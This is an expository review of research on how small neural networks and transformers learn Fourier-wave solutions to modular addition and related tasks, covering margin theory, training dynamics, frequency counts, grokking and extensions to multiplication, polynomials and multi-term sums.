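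Finding every frequency in use is weak evidence for margin maximisation. According to He and colleagues, hidden units train almost independently when the starting weights are small, and each unit settles on a frequency determined by its own random starting weights. If 500 units each picked one of 35 frequencies at random, the chance of leaving any frequency unused would be about 1 in 56,000. The margin also came close to the predicted value, which is better evidence because it requires suitable phases and heights as well.

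The theorem does rule out some other solutions. Morwani and colleagues point out that their lookup network, whose lists contain every frequency at once, has a lower margin. Their formulas imply that, at equal L2,3 norm and with its weights scaled as well as possible, the lookup network has about a sixth of the maximum margin for p = 71. This disadvantage grows roughly as the square root of p.

### The objection to the norm

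He and colleagues call the L2,3 norm non-standard because weight decay in practice penalises the sum of squared weights. Morwani and colleagues acknowledge that their proof covers only squared units with the matching norm, though they expect the result to hold in other settings.

The choice of norm can change how many frequencies a network uses. At a fixed L2,3 norm, the margin of a network with equally strong frequencies is proportional to the margin per frequency, which rises as frequencies are added. For p = 113, equal waves at the transformer's five key frequencies add up to 5 at the right answer and 2.59 at the highest-scoring wrong answer, which is 16 away, so the margin is 0.48 per frequency. Using all 56 frequencies gives a margin of 1.01 per frequency, about twice as much.

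Under ordinary weight decay, squared units give a different result. Each wave in the logits contains two factors from the input weights and one from the output weights. Suppose F frequencies have the same number of units each and share a fixed sum of squared weights. Each weight is then √F times smaller than it would be with a single frequency, and each wave is F√F times smaller. The five frequencies therefore have a margin of 2.41/(5√5) = 0.216, larger than the full set's 56.5/(56√56) = 0.135. Morwani and colleagues do not make this comparison, but it shows that the objection is more than a technicality.

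This affects ReLU units less. A ReLU unit does not square its input weights, so its output grows only as the square of its weights. The matching norm is the square root of the sum of squares, which ordinary weight decay penalises. By the same scaling argument, the margin per frequency again determines which solution is favoured, and it favours using every frequency. The theorem does not cover ReLU, but this would explain why Morwani and colleagues' ReLU network used every frequency without a special penalty.

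### How few frequencies are enough

McCracken and colleagues asked how large a margin a network can have with fewer frequencies. They model the logit of each candidate as a sum of m cosines of equal height, with the frequencies drawn at random. The margin should exceed δm, a fraction δ of the right answer's score, for every wrong answer. According to their theorem, this happens with probability at least ρ if

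m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

With p = 113 and δ = 0.1, the numerator is 9.45 and the denominator 2.45 for a success probability of 0.5, so m must exceed 3.9 and four frequencies are enough. For a probability of 0.9, m must exceed 5.2, which requires six frequencies. Five frequencies succeed with a probability of about 0.88. The inequality's lower bound on their margin is only 0.5, while the five frequencies that the transformer learned would have a margin of 2.41 if their heights were equal.

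The number of frequencies needed grows with the logarithm of p. A wrong answer can score almost as high as the correct one only if it lies close to a peak of nearly every wave. With random frequencies, the chance of that shrinks by a roughly constant factor for each frequency added. There are only p−1 wrong answers, so a few more frequencies are enough to handle a much larger modulus.

McCracken and colleagues make this quantitative by treating the m frequencies as the coordinates of a random point and adding up the volumes of the regions where some wrong answer would score too high. They replace each cosine near its peak with a parabola and approximate the volumes. They describe the argument as a heuristic, so the inequality is better read as a good estimate than an exact bound.

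The estimate also depends on δ and ρ, and McCracken and colleagues say it is unclear which values suit real networks. They chose δ = 0.156 and ρ = 0.5 because these simplify the formula to m > ln p. The minimum of five that this gives for p = 113 (ln p ≈ 4.7) is therefore not a firm prediction.

An experiment by He and colleagues measured how much each additional frequency helps. As in their test of phase ranges, they built networks of 128 units of fixed size from ideal waves, but this time they restricted the units to a subset of the 11 frequencies. They averaged the loss over all subsets of each size:

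| Frequencies | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.029 |
| 8 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 11 | 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

Four frequencies are enough to give the right answer a typical probability of about 97%. The choice of frequencies also matters. With eight frequencies, the standard deviation of the loss across subsets is more than three times its mean, so a few poor subsets account for much of the average loss.

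These weights have a fixed size, whereas training can enlarge a network's weights to make up for missing frequencies. The transformer reached a test loss close to zero with only five frequencies. Neither the inequality nor the ablation explains why training would stop at a handful, since the margin in the first and the loss in the second keep improving up to the full set.

### The effect of an embedding or another layer

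McCracken and colleagues found that changing a network's architecture can move it from using nearly every frequency to using only a few. They trained plain ReLU networks with 1,024 units per hidden layer on 90% of the input pairs for each modulus p from 59 to 66. With one-hot inputs and one hidden layer, the networks learned about p/2 frequencies. The number dropped sharply when they added a second hidden layer. It also dropped when they kept one hidden layer but gave each number a trainable vector of 128 entries, as transformers do.

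This explains why every network with few frequencies in the opening table has a trained embedding. Attention is not necessary for the drop in the number of frequencies, since these plain networks do not use it.

McCracken and colleagues then trained networks on many different moduli to see how the number of frequencies grows with the modulus. The moduli ran from 3 to 4,999 for plain networks and from 7 to 4,013 for transformers with constant or ordinary attention, and they included primes, powers of two and numbers with many divisors. Logarithmic curves fitted the average number of frequencies very well in all three types of network.

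Other settings also changed with the modulus. For plain networks, McCracken and colleagues used eight hidden units per number, so the width grew in proportion to the modulus. They also lowered the weight decay from 0.005 at p = 3 to 0.0000005 at p = 4,999. The transformers' vectors also grew. The fits are good evidence that the count grows slowly under sensible training settings, but they do not separate the effect of the modulus from that of the settings.

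McCracken and colleagues say they do not know why the drop occurs. They leave open whether training is very different in the two cases or whether the networks learn something that nobody has yet noticed.

The scaling argument from the discussion of the norm suggests that a trained embedding may be one reason some networks use only a handful of frequencies. In a plain ReLU network with one-hot inputs, a wave in the logits is a product of two layers of weights. A trained embedding adds a third factor, while weight decay still penalises the sum of squares. If F frequencies share the available weight equally, each wave is again smaller by a factor of F√F. For p = 113, the transformer's five frequencies would then give a margin 60% larger than the full set would. A second hidden layer also adds a factor, which would explain why it has a similar effect.

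This estimate assumes that training comes close to the maximum margin, that all frequencies are equally strong and that biases have no effect. It is a conjecture that fits the experiments but does not show how a frequency disappears during training. A shared embedding might also reduce the number of frequencies in another way, because a frequency that grows early in the embedding becomes stronger for every unit at once. Without a shared embedding, each unit can settle on a frequency independently.

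The mismatch is only partly explained. For networks with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs, theory gives good reasons to expect every frequency, and there is a full proof for squared units under the matching norm. For networks with an embedding or more layers, McCracken and colleagues have identified what triggers the drop in the number of frequencies and shown that a few are enough, but the mechanism is still unknown.

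### The learning rule also matters

The number of frequencies a network uses can change even when the architecture stays the same. In November 2026, Sager and colleagues reported experiments on plain ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 256 units, one-hot inputs and p = 31, which allows 15 frequencies. They ranked the frequencies by their strength in the first layer's weights, then counted how many of the strongest they had to keep, with the rest removed, for the network to recover 95% of its test accuracy.

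Networks trained with Adam, a standard method of gradient descent, needed 6.7 frequencies on average, while those trained with deep feedback control needed 9.3. In deep feedback control, a controller pushes the network's output towards the right answer, and each layer learns from the difference between its activity with and without the controller.

Since the two methods differ in many ways, Sager and colleagues also tried a smaller change. They kept Adam but first rescaled the gradients in the first hidden layer, so that every unit received a gradient of the same size. They call this credit equalisation. The table shows the average test accuracy over five runs when only some of the frequencies remain:

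| Frequencies kept | Adam, strongest | Equalised, strongest | Adam, random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | 14% | 10% |
| 4 | 57% | 42% | 21% |
| 6 | 86% | 69% | 40% |
| 8 | 97% | 86% | 58% |
| 10 | 100% | 93% | 76% |
| 12 | 100% | 96% | 90% |

Equalised networks depend on more frequencies than networks trained with ordinary Adam. Removing the four strongest frequencies left the equalised networks with 73% accuracy and the others with 44%. Both kinds still rely more on their strongest frequencies than on random ones.

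These counts are not directly comparable with the transformer's five. That count relied on loss, which is a stricter test than accuracy.

Credit equalisation had its largest effect on the number of hidden units in use, which is the main subject of the study. Judging by the evenness of the units' output weights, the network effectively used about 154 of its 256 units with Adam and 254 with equalisation. The units also became purer, as the strongest frequency's average share of a unit's input weights rose from 67% to 88%. Equalised networks are thus closer to the maximum-margin solution, with purer units and more frequencies, although their test accuracy was about two percentage points lower.

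Sager and colleagues traced the change in the number of units to the balance between gradient and weight decay. A unit that receives only a small gradient loses its weights to decay and falls out of use. When they left the gradients unchanged and adjusted only each unit's decay, almost all the units stayed in use. If frequencies disappear along with the units that carry them, the same balance would also help determine how many frequencies a network keeps.

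## Can theory predict that training will find these waves?

The derived solution proves that suitable weights exist, and the margin maximisation result shows that waves give the largest margin for weights of a given size. Neither result shows that gradient descent reaches waves from a random start. Three groups have tried to show this by calculating how the weights of small networks change during training. Their calculations largely agree about the early part of training, while the weights are still small.

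### How a wave grows from small weights

He et al. analyse a plain network of squared units that uses one list for both inputs. It trains on the complete addition table with cross-entropy loss and no weight decay. They use gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

If all the weights are tiny, the logits are tiny too, and the network gives every candidate answer a probability of about 1/p. Hidden units affect one another's gradients only through these probabilities. As long as the probabilities stay nearly equal, each unit trains as if it were alone, and lowering the loss amounts to raising the average margin.

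The frequencies within a unit separate as well. For each frequency, let h_in and h_out be the heights of the waves in the unit's input and output lists. Let D = 2φ1 − φ3 be the phase mismatch, which is zero when the unit satisfies the phase condition. At this stage the three numbers change at these rates:

rate of h_in = 2p · h_in · h_out · cos D

rate of h_out = p · h_in² · cos D

rate of D = −p · (4h_out + h_in²/h_out) · sin D

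(The published version of the last equation has a minus sign inside the bracket. It should be a plus, because the two phases rotate towards each other and their speeds add.)

The equations follow from the fact that squaring doubles an angle. An input wave with phase φ1 produces a wave in a+b with phase 2φ1, so the gradient pushes the output list towards a wave with that phase. If the output wave's phase differs from 2φ1 by D, the component of the push that changes the wave's height is proportional to cos D, and the component that shifts its phase is proportional to sin D. When D is zero, the whole push makes the wave taller.

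When the mismatch is above 90 degrees, cos D is negative and the waves shrink at first. They keep rotating and grow once the mismatch falls below 90 degrees. A mismatch of exactly 180 degrees would persist, but any disturbance ends it.

A unit can nearly satisfy the phase condition while its weights are still too small to affect the predictions much. The equations keep the product h_in² · h_out · sin D constant, so the mismatch D shrinks as the waves grow. If the two heights start equal and D starts at 90 degrees, D falls to about 4 degrees by the time the output wave's height has doubled.

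He et al. prove two theorems for units that start with one randomly chosen frequency, at the same small height κ in the input and output lists. They prove in one that, if κ is small relative to the network's width, all other frequencies stay negligible compared with κ until the weights have grown by a constant factor.

The other theorem shows that, in a simplified flow without the remaining approximation errors, alignment takes a time of order 1/(pκ), with a factor that depends on the initial mismatch. If the starting phases are independent and uniform, an infinitely wide network ends with uniformly distributed input phases and each output phase exactly twice the corresponding input phase. The uniform distribution matches the even spread of phases that He and colleagues measured in trained networks.

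Both theorems assume that each unit has a single frequency from the start. They show that training preserves and aligns a pure wave, but not how one emerges from random weights.

### The race between frequencies

A random list contains waves of every frequency. Because the growth equations multiply heights together, tall waves grow faster than short ones, and small differences in height increase. If two perfectly aligned waves in the same unit differ in height by 10%, then according to the equations, the shorter one has grown only tenfold when the taller one has grown 100-fold.

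He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism. Each frequency's ticket is its starting heights and starting mismatch, and the frequency that starts with large heights and a small mismatch comes to dominate the unit. At this stage the frequencies do not hinder one another, and the dominant one grows faster than the rest.

Their proof covers only the part of this claim about mismatch. It shows that if all the frequencies in a unit start with equal heights, the one with the smallest mismatch wins, with a probability that approaches 1 as p grows. The winner dominates after a time of order log(p)/(pκ). The evidence for the effect of starting height is experimental. He and colleagues trained units from many combinations of height and mismatch, and after 10,000 steps the waves that had started taller and better aligned were the tallest.

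Because the frequency that comes to dominate each unit is random, the mechanism is consistent with the full set of frequencies found in wide plain networks with one-hot inputs. The analysis does not cover a trained embedding, so it does not predict the transformer's five frequencies.

It also barely covers ReLU units, even though He and colleagues used ReLU in most of their experiments. For ReLU, they analyse a gradient step on a unit that already has pure waves. In the limit of large p, if the phases are aligned, the step reinforces the main wave without rotating it, apart from the small push towards multiples of its frequency.

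### Waves learned one at a time

In *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues study when each wave affects the output. Like Gromov, they use squared units, separate lists for a and b, and mean squared error. Their network starts from very small weights and trains on the complete table.

Kunin and colleagues divide the hidden units into dormant ones, whose weights are still tiny, and active ones, which shape the output. While the loss is flat, each dormant unit turns towards the weights whose output best matches the remaining error. A unit's utility measures how good this match is, and units with higher utility grow faster. When a unit becomes large enough to affect the output, the active units adjust together and the loss drops. The process then repeats with the remaining error.

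This analysis allows inputs other than one-hot vectors. Kunin and colleagues choose a list of p numbers, called the template, and represent the number a by the template shifted a places. The target is the template shifted a+b places. A template can contain some frequencies more strongly than others, and the network learns the strongest first.

Their theorem gives the weights with the highest utility. All three lists are cosines at the template's strongest frequency, with equal heights and phases that satisfy Gromov's condition, adjusted for the template's own phase. Another theorem shows that if a group of such units becomes active at the same time, six units are enough to learn the wave completely, the same number per frequency as in Tian's exact solution. The utility then has the same form without that frequency, so the weights with the highest utility are now at the next strongest frequency.

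In the paper's example, p is 20 and the template is the sum of three waves, with frequencies 1, 3 and 5 and Fourier components 10, 5 and 2.5. The formula for the loss gives 6.56 at the start, 1.56 after the first wave, 0.31 after the second and zero after the third. A network of 18 hidden units trained by gradient descent followed this sequence closely. The minimum wait for a wave is inversely proportional to the cube of its component, so halving the component makes the minimum wait eight times as long for units of the same starting size.

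Kunin and colleagues also state that the utility has no other local maxima, so that nearly every dormant unit should turn to the strongest frequency, but their own formula contradicts this. The utility is a sum over frequencies, and each term is a product of three heights. Suppose a unit of fixed size has a pure wave at a weaker frequency. Mixing in a small amount ε of the strongest frequency raises the utility by a term of order ε³ but lowers it by a term of order ε². A pure wave at any frequency in the template is therefore a local maximum, and a unit's starting weights can lead it to a weaker frequency, as in the race that He and colleagues describe. Units at the strongest frequency still have the highest utility, which can preserve the order of the drops.

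A one-hot input is the template with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and all its nonzero frequencies have equal components. Each frequency therefore has the same maximum utility and lowers the loss by the same amount, 1/p, so the theory doesn't predict the order in which the network learns them. For p = 113, the loss would fall from 0.496 to zero in 56 equal steps of 0.009. The starting weights have to determine the order, and if several frequencies emerge at almost the same time, the separate steps may not be visible.

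The result also fits the conjecture that a frequency which grows early in a trained embedding gains an advantage in every hidden unit. Kunin and colleagues keep the encoding fixed, so their theorems do not show this.

The proof that the two-step procedure converges to gradient flow covers only a much simpler kind of linear network. For modular addition, the evidence that the two agree comes from simulations.

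### A single unit that never learns a wave

Even if every hidden unit trains almost independently, a ReLU unit is not guaranteed to end up with one frequency. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) studies a network with one ReLU unit, trained on the complete table with cross-entropy and no weight decay. One unit cannot solve the task, but it could still settle on a wave. Memana shows that for every prime p ≥ 5, the unit fails to settle on one with positive probability.

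The construction starts with a unit that is active in only one cell of the table, a = b = 0, where the right answer is 0. For p = 7, the following weights meet its conditions:

| | Entry 0 at the start | Other entries at the start | Entry 0 at the end | Other entries at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both input lists | 0.5 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Output list | −1 | 0 | −0.70 | −0.05 |

In the active cell the unit's total is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Everywhere else the total is negative, so ReLU gives zero. The output weight is lower for answer 0 than for the other answers, so the unit's activity makes the right answer less likely.

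Gradient descent can fix this by raising the output weight for answer 0 or by making the unit less active. It does both at once. Let s be the total in the active cell and g the amount by which the other output weights exceed the one for answer 0. While the unit is active, training keeps this quantity constant:

g² − (p/(2(p−1))) · s²

In the example it equals 1 − 7/12 = 0.417, so g is still √0.417, or 0.65, when s reaches zero. The unit has shut off before its output weights are right. Because it outputs zero in all 49 cells, the gradient vanishes and the weights stay where they are. Researchers call this a dying ReLU.

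In each final list, all entries are equal except one. Apart from its constant part, such a list contains every frequency with the same amplitude, so each of the (p−1)/2 frequencies accounts for 2/(p−1) of the remaining squared size. That share is a third for p = 7 and 1.8% for p = 113.

This exact starting point has probability zero, but small changes to the weights lead to nearly the same outcome, so a region around it also fails. Independent Gaussian starting weights fall in that region with positive probability. The condition for failure compares the sizes of s and g, so scaling all the weights down does not prevent the failure.

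The unit can also stay active and memorise. In an appendix drafted with the model GPT-5.6 Sol, Memana starts from a unit that is again active only for a = b = 0, but whose output list already favours answer 0. Training strengthens that response without limit. As the weights for a = 0 and b = 0 grow, they push the totals in the rest of that row and column up towards zero. Answer 0 is wrong in those cells, so training holds their totals at zero. The unit still responds to only one cell of the table, and every frequency again has a share of 2/(p−1).

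Both constructions require exactly one active cell, which is rare. For independent Gaussian starting weights, the probability is 1 divided by the number of ways to choose p objects from 2p, which is 1 in 3,432 for p = 7 and less than 1 in 10⁶⁶ for p = 113. Units with more active cells might also fail, but these constructions do not show how often.

The counterexample therefore rules out a theorem that holds for every active ReLU unit, but it provides little evidence about a typical one. It does not contradict the theorems of He and colleagues, which concern squared units. Memana extends the counterexample to gradient descent with fixed steps and to smooth activation functions that are exactly zero for negative totals. The case of functions that are positive everywhere is still open, and the proofs do not cover Adam or random batches.

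### Deriving the waves from the data

Wang and colleagues objected that He and colleagues had written the weights as waves because earlier work had found waves there. Wang's group set out to derive the waves from the training examples alone, using probability signatures. These are tables of conditional probabilities, such as how often each combination of b and answer occurs when a has a given value.

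On the complete table, all p answers are equally likely when only a is known, so the leading effect of the activation function's linear part drops out. The function's curvature at zero, multiplied by the joint probabilities of b and the answer, drives early learning instead.

For each value of a, these joint probabilities form a table that shifts b by a places. Shifting by 2 and then by 3 gives the same result as shifting by 3 and then by 2. Because all the shifts commute, they share a set of eigenvectors, which are lists of numbers that each shift only multiplies by a constant. For cyclic shifts, these eigenvectors are the complex Fourier waves. The training equations again separate by frequency when written in terms of these waves.

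This explains why waves are the natural coordinates for the problem. But the objection to He and colleagues is weaker than it sounds, because any list of numbers can be written as a sum of waves. They calculated that the frequencies would separate rather than assuming it.

Wang and colleagues add weight decay to the equations. If a unit's three waves are aligned and have the same height h, each grows at the rate

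C · h² − λ · h

where λ is the weight decay and C depends on the activation function and the data. The wave grows only if h starts above λ/C. Weight decay thus sets a threshold, and units whose waves all start below it fade away. In experiments with 2,000 hidden units and p = 113, most units did shrink towards zero, while a few grew and became nearly pure waves.

The strictest test of the theory was to predict which frequency would become dominant in individual units. Wang and colleagues trained a small network with p = 7 and 50 GELU units, and ran their simplified equations from the same starting weights. About half the units developed a dominant frequency, and the equations predicted it correctly in 93% of those. Guessing among the three possible frequencies would be right about a third of the time.

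The statistics also explain why the loss on wrong labels falls faster than the loss on correct ones early in training. Two examples reduce each other's loss if they have the same answer and share an input. Two correctly labelled examples never do both, because each answer occurs once in every row and column of the table. With 10% random labels, a wrongly labelled example has about 2 such partners on average, and a correctly labelled one has 0.2.

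When the table is incomplete, Wang and colleagues treat the missing cells as random error that averages out. They do not claim that their approximation holds throughout training. Their derivation also does not apply directly to ReLU, because ReLU's curvature is undefined at zero.

### Does grokking need regularisation?

None of these theories predicts how long grokking takes. The experiments behind the two explanations of 2023 gave conflicting results on whether grokking needs regularisation, such as weight decay or dropout. Nanda and colleagues found that their networks did not grok without it, and that reducing weight decay lengthened the delay. Gromov consistently saw grokking with plain gradient descent and no regularisation, and knew that the earlier post by Nanda and Lieberum had claimed otherwise.

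His runs show that regularisation is not always necessary, but Nanda and colleagues could still be right about their transformers, because the experiments differed in several ways.

One difference is the loss. With cross-entropy, a network that gets all its training pairs right can keep lowering the loss by scaling up its logits, without learning new features. Mean squared error prevents this because it penalises a right answer's logit for exceeding 1. Gromov suggests that beyond a certain point, a network can reduce the training loss further only by learning the right features, which fits mean squared error better than cross-entropy.

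The amount of data may matter too. Gromov trained on 49% of the pairs in his main run, compared with 30% for the transformer, and found that regularisation and adaptive optimisers such as AdamW reduced the share needed. But more data is not always enough. Wang and colleagues trained on 80% of the pairs with cross-entropy and 10% wrong labels, and varied the weight decay:

| Weight decay | Result |
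|---|---|
| 0 | Fits all training labels, including the wrong ones, and fails on held-out pairs |
| 0.0001 | Fits all training labels and answers nearly all held-out pairs correctly |
| 0.0005 | Generalises and forgets the wrong labels |
| 0.001 | Does not learn |

Some networks may need more training. Power and colleagues' division network, trained without weight decay, took close to a million steps to generalise, whereas Nanda and colleagues' main transformer run lasted 40,000. If a network has not grokked by the end of a run of ordinary length, we cannot tell whether it would do so much later or never. Nobody has varied the loss, the data, the architecture and the running time separately, so it is not clear which explains the disagreement.

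### Two accounts of the stages of training

Nanda and colleagues divide training into three phases, and so do He and colleagues, but the boundaries mean different things:

| | Nanda and colleagues | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Transformer, p = 113 | Plain network, p = 23 |
| Early | Memorisation, to step 1,400 | Memorisation, to about step 2,200 |
| Middle | Circuit formation, to step 9,400: test loss stays flat and the weights shrink | First generalisation stage, to about step 10,000: test loss falls sharply and the weights grow |
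| Late | Cleanup, to step 14,000: test loss drops suddenly and the weights shrink faster | Second generalisation stage: test accuracy creeps up to 100% and the weights shrink |

Nanda and colleagues defined their phases of training with two measurements. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the logits. Excluded loss is the training loss after removing those frequencies. During circuit formation, excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall while the ordinary training and test losses barely move, so the network is coming to rely on waves before its test results improve. Weight decay then removes the memorised part, and test accuracy jumps.

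In He and colleagues' run, the jump comes in the middle stage, when training keeps enlarging the dominant wave in each unit while weight decay removes the others. Weight decay acts almost alone only in the last stage, when the training loss is close to zero, and that stage is slow as a result.

The two accounts also differ on when the waves appear. Nanda et al. found that the network did not use its final frequencies during memorisation. He et al. found that by the end of that stage, a single frequency had begun to stand out in each unit, mixed with noise. Both can be right, because He et al. looked at the weights, while Nanda et al. measured what the waves contributed to the answers.

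The plain network memorised the training pairs in an unexpected order. It first learned the pairs whose mirror image was also in the training set, since the shared input weights meant that learning one helped it learn the other. Its accuracy on the other training pairs had dropped to zero by about step 1,000, and it learned them afterwards.

Weights do not always shrink during grokking. In Gromov's run without weight decay, they began to grow when generalisation began. Restricted and excluded loss cannot serve as forecasts either, because calculating them requires knowing the final frequencies. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when the jump to generalisation will come.

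Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, show that a network can learn to generalise while its training loss barely changes. They trained plain ReLU networks for p = 31 with a simplified form of the optimiser Muon, which takes steps of fixed length however small the gradient is. In all 20 runs, between steps 4,500 and 12,000 (a window chosen in advance), training accuracy stayed at 100% and the training loss varied by less than 8%, while accuracy on held-out pairs rose from zero to over 90%.

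The hidden layer also changed, with the share of its variation that depends only on a+b rising from about 2% to 12%. Even the maximum-margin network of squared units reaches only 40%, so 100% is not the target. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also fitted new output weights to the hidden units, using only the training pairs and leaving the network unchanged. The new weights reached 90% accuracy on held-out pairs more than 3,000 steps before the network did. The hidden features were therefore good enough to generalise before the network's own output weights were.

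Two theorems show that such a window can exist when training starts from specially constructed weights. In one, the training loss stays within about 0.02 of the loss from uniform guessing, and the network gets every training pair right throughout, while held-out accuracy rises from zero to 100%. In the other, the loss stays within 5% of a chosen level, which can be any positive number. The theorems do not show that training from random weights leads to these starting points.

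## Does the agreement extend beyond the sum of two numbers?

Gromov's derivation also covers functions of two numbers other than a+b, and later work has extended derivation, reverse engineering or both to products, longer sums and permutations.

### Functions built on a sum

In the derived solution, the number a matters only through its input list, cos(w_k a + φ1). To compute f1(a) + f2(b) instead, for any two functions f1 and f2, it is enough to change the input lists:

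u(a) = cos(w_k f1(a) + φ1)

v(b) = cos(w_k f2(b) + φ2)

Gromov extended the derived solution to a² + b², and both the derived weights and a trained network reached 100% accuracy. The input weights become waves in a² and b², so they look irregular when plotted against a and b. The rest of the calculation stays the same.

Gromov extends the formula to a function F of the sum by writing the output list as cos(w_k F⁻¹(c) + φ3), which gives each candidate c the wave for the sum that leads to c. Squaring has no unique inverse, so the formula fails for some inputs to (a+b)². Modulo 7, for example, the sums 3 and 4 both have the square 2. If the output list uses the root 3 for candidate 2, the network fails on every pair that adds up to 4.

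For p = 97, the formula works for the sum 0 and for one root of each of the 48 nonzero squares. That makes 49 of 97 sums, or 50.5%, in line with the roughly 51% that Gromov measured. Gromov found that the trained network's logits have peaks for both roots, while the formula has peaks for only one.

Giving each candidate the sum of the waves for all its roots repairs the formula. With every frequency in use, p = 7 and a+b = 4, candidate 2 then scores C(1) + C(0) = 2.5. Candidates 1 and 4 score −1, candidate 0 scores −0.5, and the three candidates without a square root score 0. The same repair works for any function F that takes at least two values. This short calculation, which is not in Gromov's paper, shows that waves can represent both roots and that the 51% comes from his choice of output list.

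Tasks that are equally easy to solve with the formulas can still require different amounts of training data. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) compares transformers trained on different shares of the pairs for p = 97. With 30% of the pairs, they learned a+b, a−b and ab, but reached only 3.1% accuracy on held-out pairs for 2a+b, which they needed 50% of the pairs to learn.

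In a plain network with separate input lists for a and b, 2a+b is a+b with the values of a renamed. Transformers usually have one embedding for both inputs. A wave of frequency k in 2a+b requires frequency 2k for a and frequency k for b, so a shared embedding has to contain both frequencies. This may explain the difference between transformers and plain networks.

### Multiplication and discrete logarithms

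Gromov's networks also learned multiplication, but he could not find a formula for the weights. The missing step is the renaming that Power and colleagues had pointed out in 2022. For a prime p, there is always a number g, called a primitive root, whose powers run through all the nonzero numbers. For p = 7, one such number is 3:

| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to that power, modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

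The exponent is the number's discrete logarithm. Multiplying 5 by 4 modulo 7 amounts to adding their logarithms, 5 and 4. The sum is 9, which is 3 modulo 6, and the number with logarithm 3 is 6. Direct multiplication gives the same answer, since 20 is 6 modulo 7.

*Grokking Modular Polynomials* turns this into weights. The input list for a is cos(2πk·log(a)/(p−1) + φ1), the other two lists change in the same way, and the phase condition stays as it was. Zero has no logarithm, so it gets a hidden unit of its own, with weight 1 for a = 0, for b = 0 and for the answer 0. All other units have weight 0 in those places. If either input is zero, the extra unit raises the logit of 0, while the waves from the other units nearly cancel. (The waves need a height equal to the cube root of 2/(N−1), where N is the number of hidden units. The published formula has the reciprocal by mistake.)

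The paper also reports that, in a trained network with 500 hidden units and p = 97, the weights became periodic when arranged in logarithmic order as the network generalised. This comparison tests only how wave-like the weights are, not the phase condition.

When the modulus is prime, any nonzero frequency can take the place of any other. Multiplication also breaks this symmetry, because the logarithms add modulo p−1, which is even. With p = 7, the new modulus is 6. A wave of frequency 3 has only two values, one for even logarithms and one for odd, and a wave of frequency 2 repeats after three steps. Only frequency 1 gives all six numbers their own points on the circle.

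Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*, found the logarithmic order in the training of transformers on multiplication modulo 97. Xu identified the directions in which the attention weights changed most over 20 successive steps. Moving the weights slightly along such a direction changes the network's internal activations more for some pairs (a, b) than for others. Xu averaged these changes over pairs with the same product and looked for waves in the averages.

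An even spread would give each frequency about 2% of the power. With the products in ordinary order, the strongest frequency in the leading direction had only 5.4%. In logarithmic order, frequency 29 had 32% and was also the strongest in the next two directions. As a control, Xu applied the logarithmic order to a network trained on addition, and the concentration fell to between a fifth and a third of its former value.

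This is good evidence that logarithms give the right order, but weaker evidence that the finished network relies on a single frequency. Xu measured the direction of training updates rather than the finished network, and two thirds of the power was at other frequencies.

For a² + b², Xu found no dominant frequency in any of five orderings. Xu suggests that the network combines addition with multiplication, using a² + b² = (a+b)² − 2ab, but features based on this idea explained only 16% of the variance. Gromov's formula solves the task without such a combination. It uses all frequencies equally, so the lack of a dominant frequency is not evidence against it.

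### Polynomials that training does not find

Derived networks can also compute polynomials that, according to *Grokking Modular Polynomials*, neither plain networks nor transformers learn by training. The paper combines several derived networks to compute polynomials such as 2a⁴b + a²b² + 3ab³. One network computes each term, a softmax step makes its output nearly one-hot, and a final network adds the terms. The combined network was right on every input pair for all six three-term polynomials tested, three for p = 97 and three for p = 23.

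The paper conjectures that training succeeds on functions of the form h(g1(a) + g2(b)), and its experiments suggest that other polynomials are much harder. The test used 5,000 squared units and half of the pairs. The table gives accuracy on held-out pairs for p = 97:

| Function of this form | Accuracy | With an extra term | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4a + b²)³ | 100% | (4a + b²)³ + ab | 2.27% |
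| (2a + 3b)⁴ | 100% | (2a + 3b)⁴ − a² | 3.93% |
| (5a³ + 2b⁴)² | 100% | (5a³ + 2b⁴)² − b | 72.32% |

The last row and a² + ab + b², which does not have the required form, are both reasons to doubt a sharp boundary. Xu's transformers failed to learn this polynomial from half of the pairs, but Gromov's network reached about 97% accuracy when trained on 73% of them and needed more than 95% of them for perfect accuracy. On a³ + ab² + b, his network never got above 1% accuracy, even with 90% of the pairs. The form seems to separate functions that need little data from functions that need much more, some of which the networks may be unable to learn with any amount of data.

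Multiplication fits the conjecture only loosely. The logarithms add modulo p−1 instead of p, and zero needs separate treatment.

### Sums of many numbers

For sums of k numbers, the derived solution uses k-th powers instead of squares. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, proved how many units are enough for the maximum-margin solution, using the norm that matches the k-th power. The width is

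2^(2k−2) · (p−1)

For k = 2, this equals the 4(p−1) found by Morwani and colleagues. Each unit in the best network again has a single frequency, and the phases of its k input lists add up to the phase of its output list. The network as a whole uses all (p−1)/2 frequencies.

The formula matches an extension of the eight-unit construction described earlier. Written out in sines and cosines of the separate numbers, a wave in a1 + … + ak − c is a sum of 2^k products. To form one product of k input factors from k-th powers takes 2^(k−1) units. Multiplying the two gives 2^(2k−1) units for each frequency, so every additional number makes the network four times as wide:

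| Numbers added | Units per frequency | Width for p = 47 | Cells in the addition table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 184 | 2,209 |
| 3 | 32 | 736 | 103,823 |
| 4 | 128 | 2,944 | 4,879,681 |
| 5 | 512 | 11,776 | 229,345,007 |

Each additional number in the sum makes the table to be learned 47 times larger, so the table grows much faster than the network. Still, a sum of ten numbers would require about 12 million units.

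Li and colleagues trained a network with 2,944 units on half of the table of modular sums of four numbers. Its units learned almost pure waves, spread nearly evenly over all 23 frequencies. The researchers also observed that grokking becomes less pronounced as k, the number of terms in the sum, increases.

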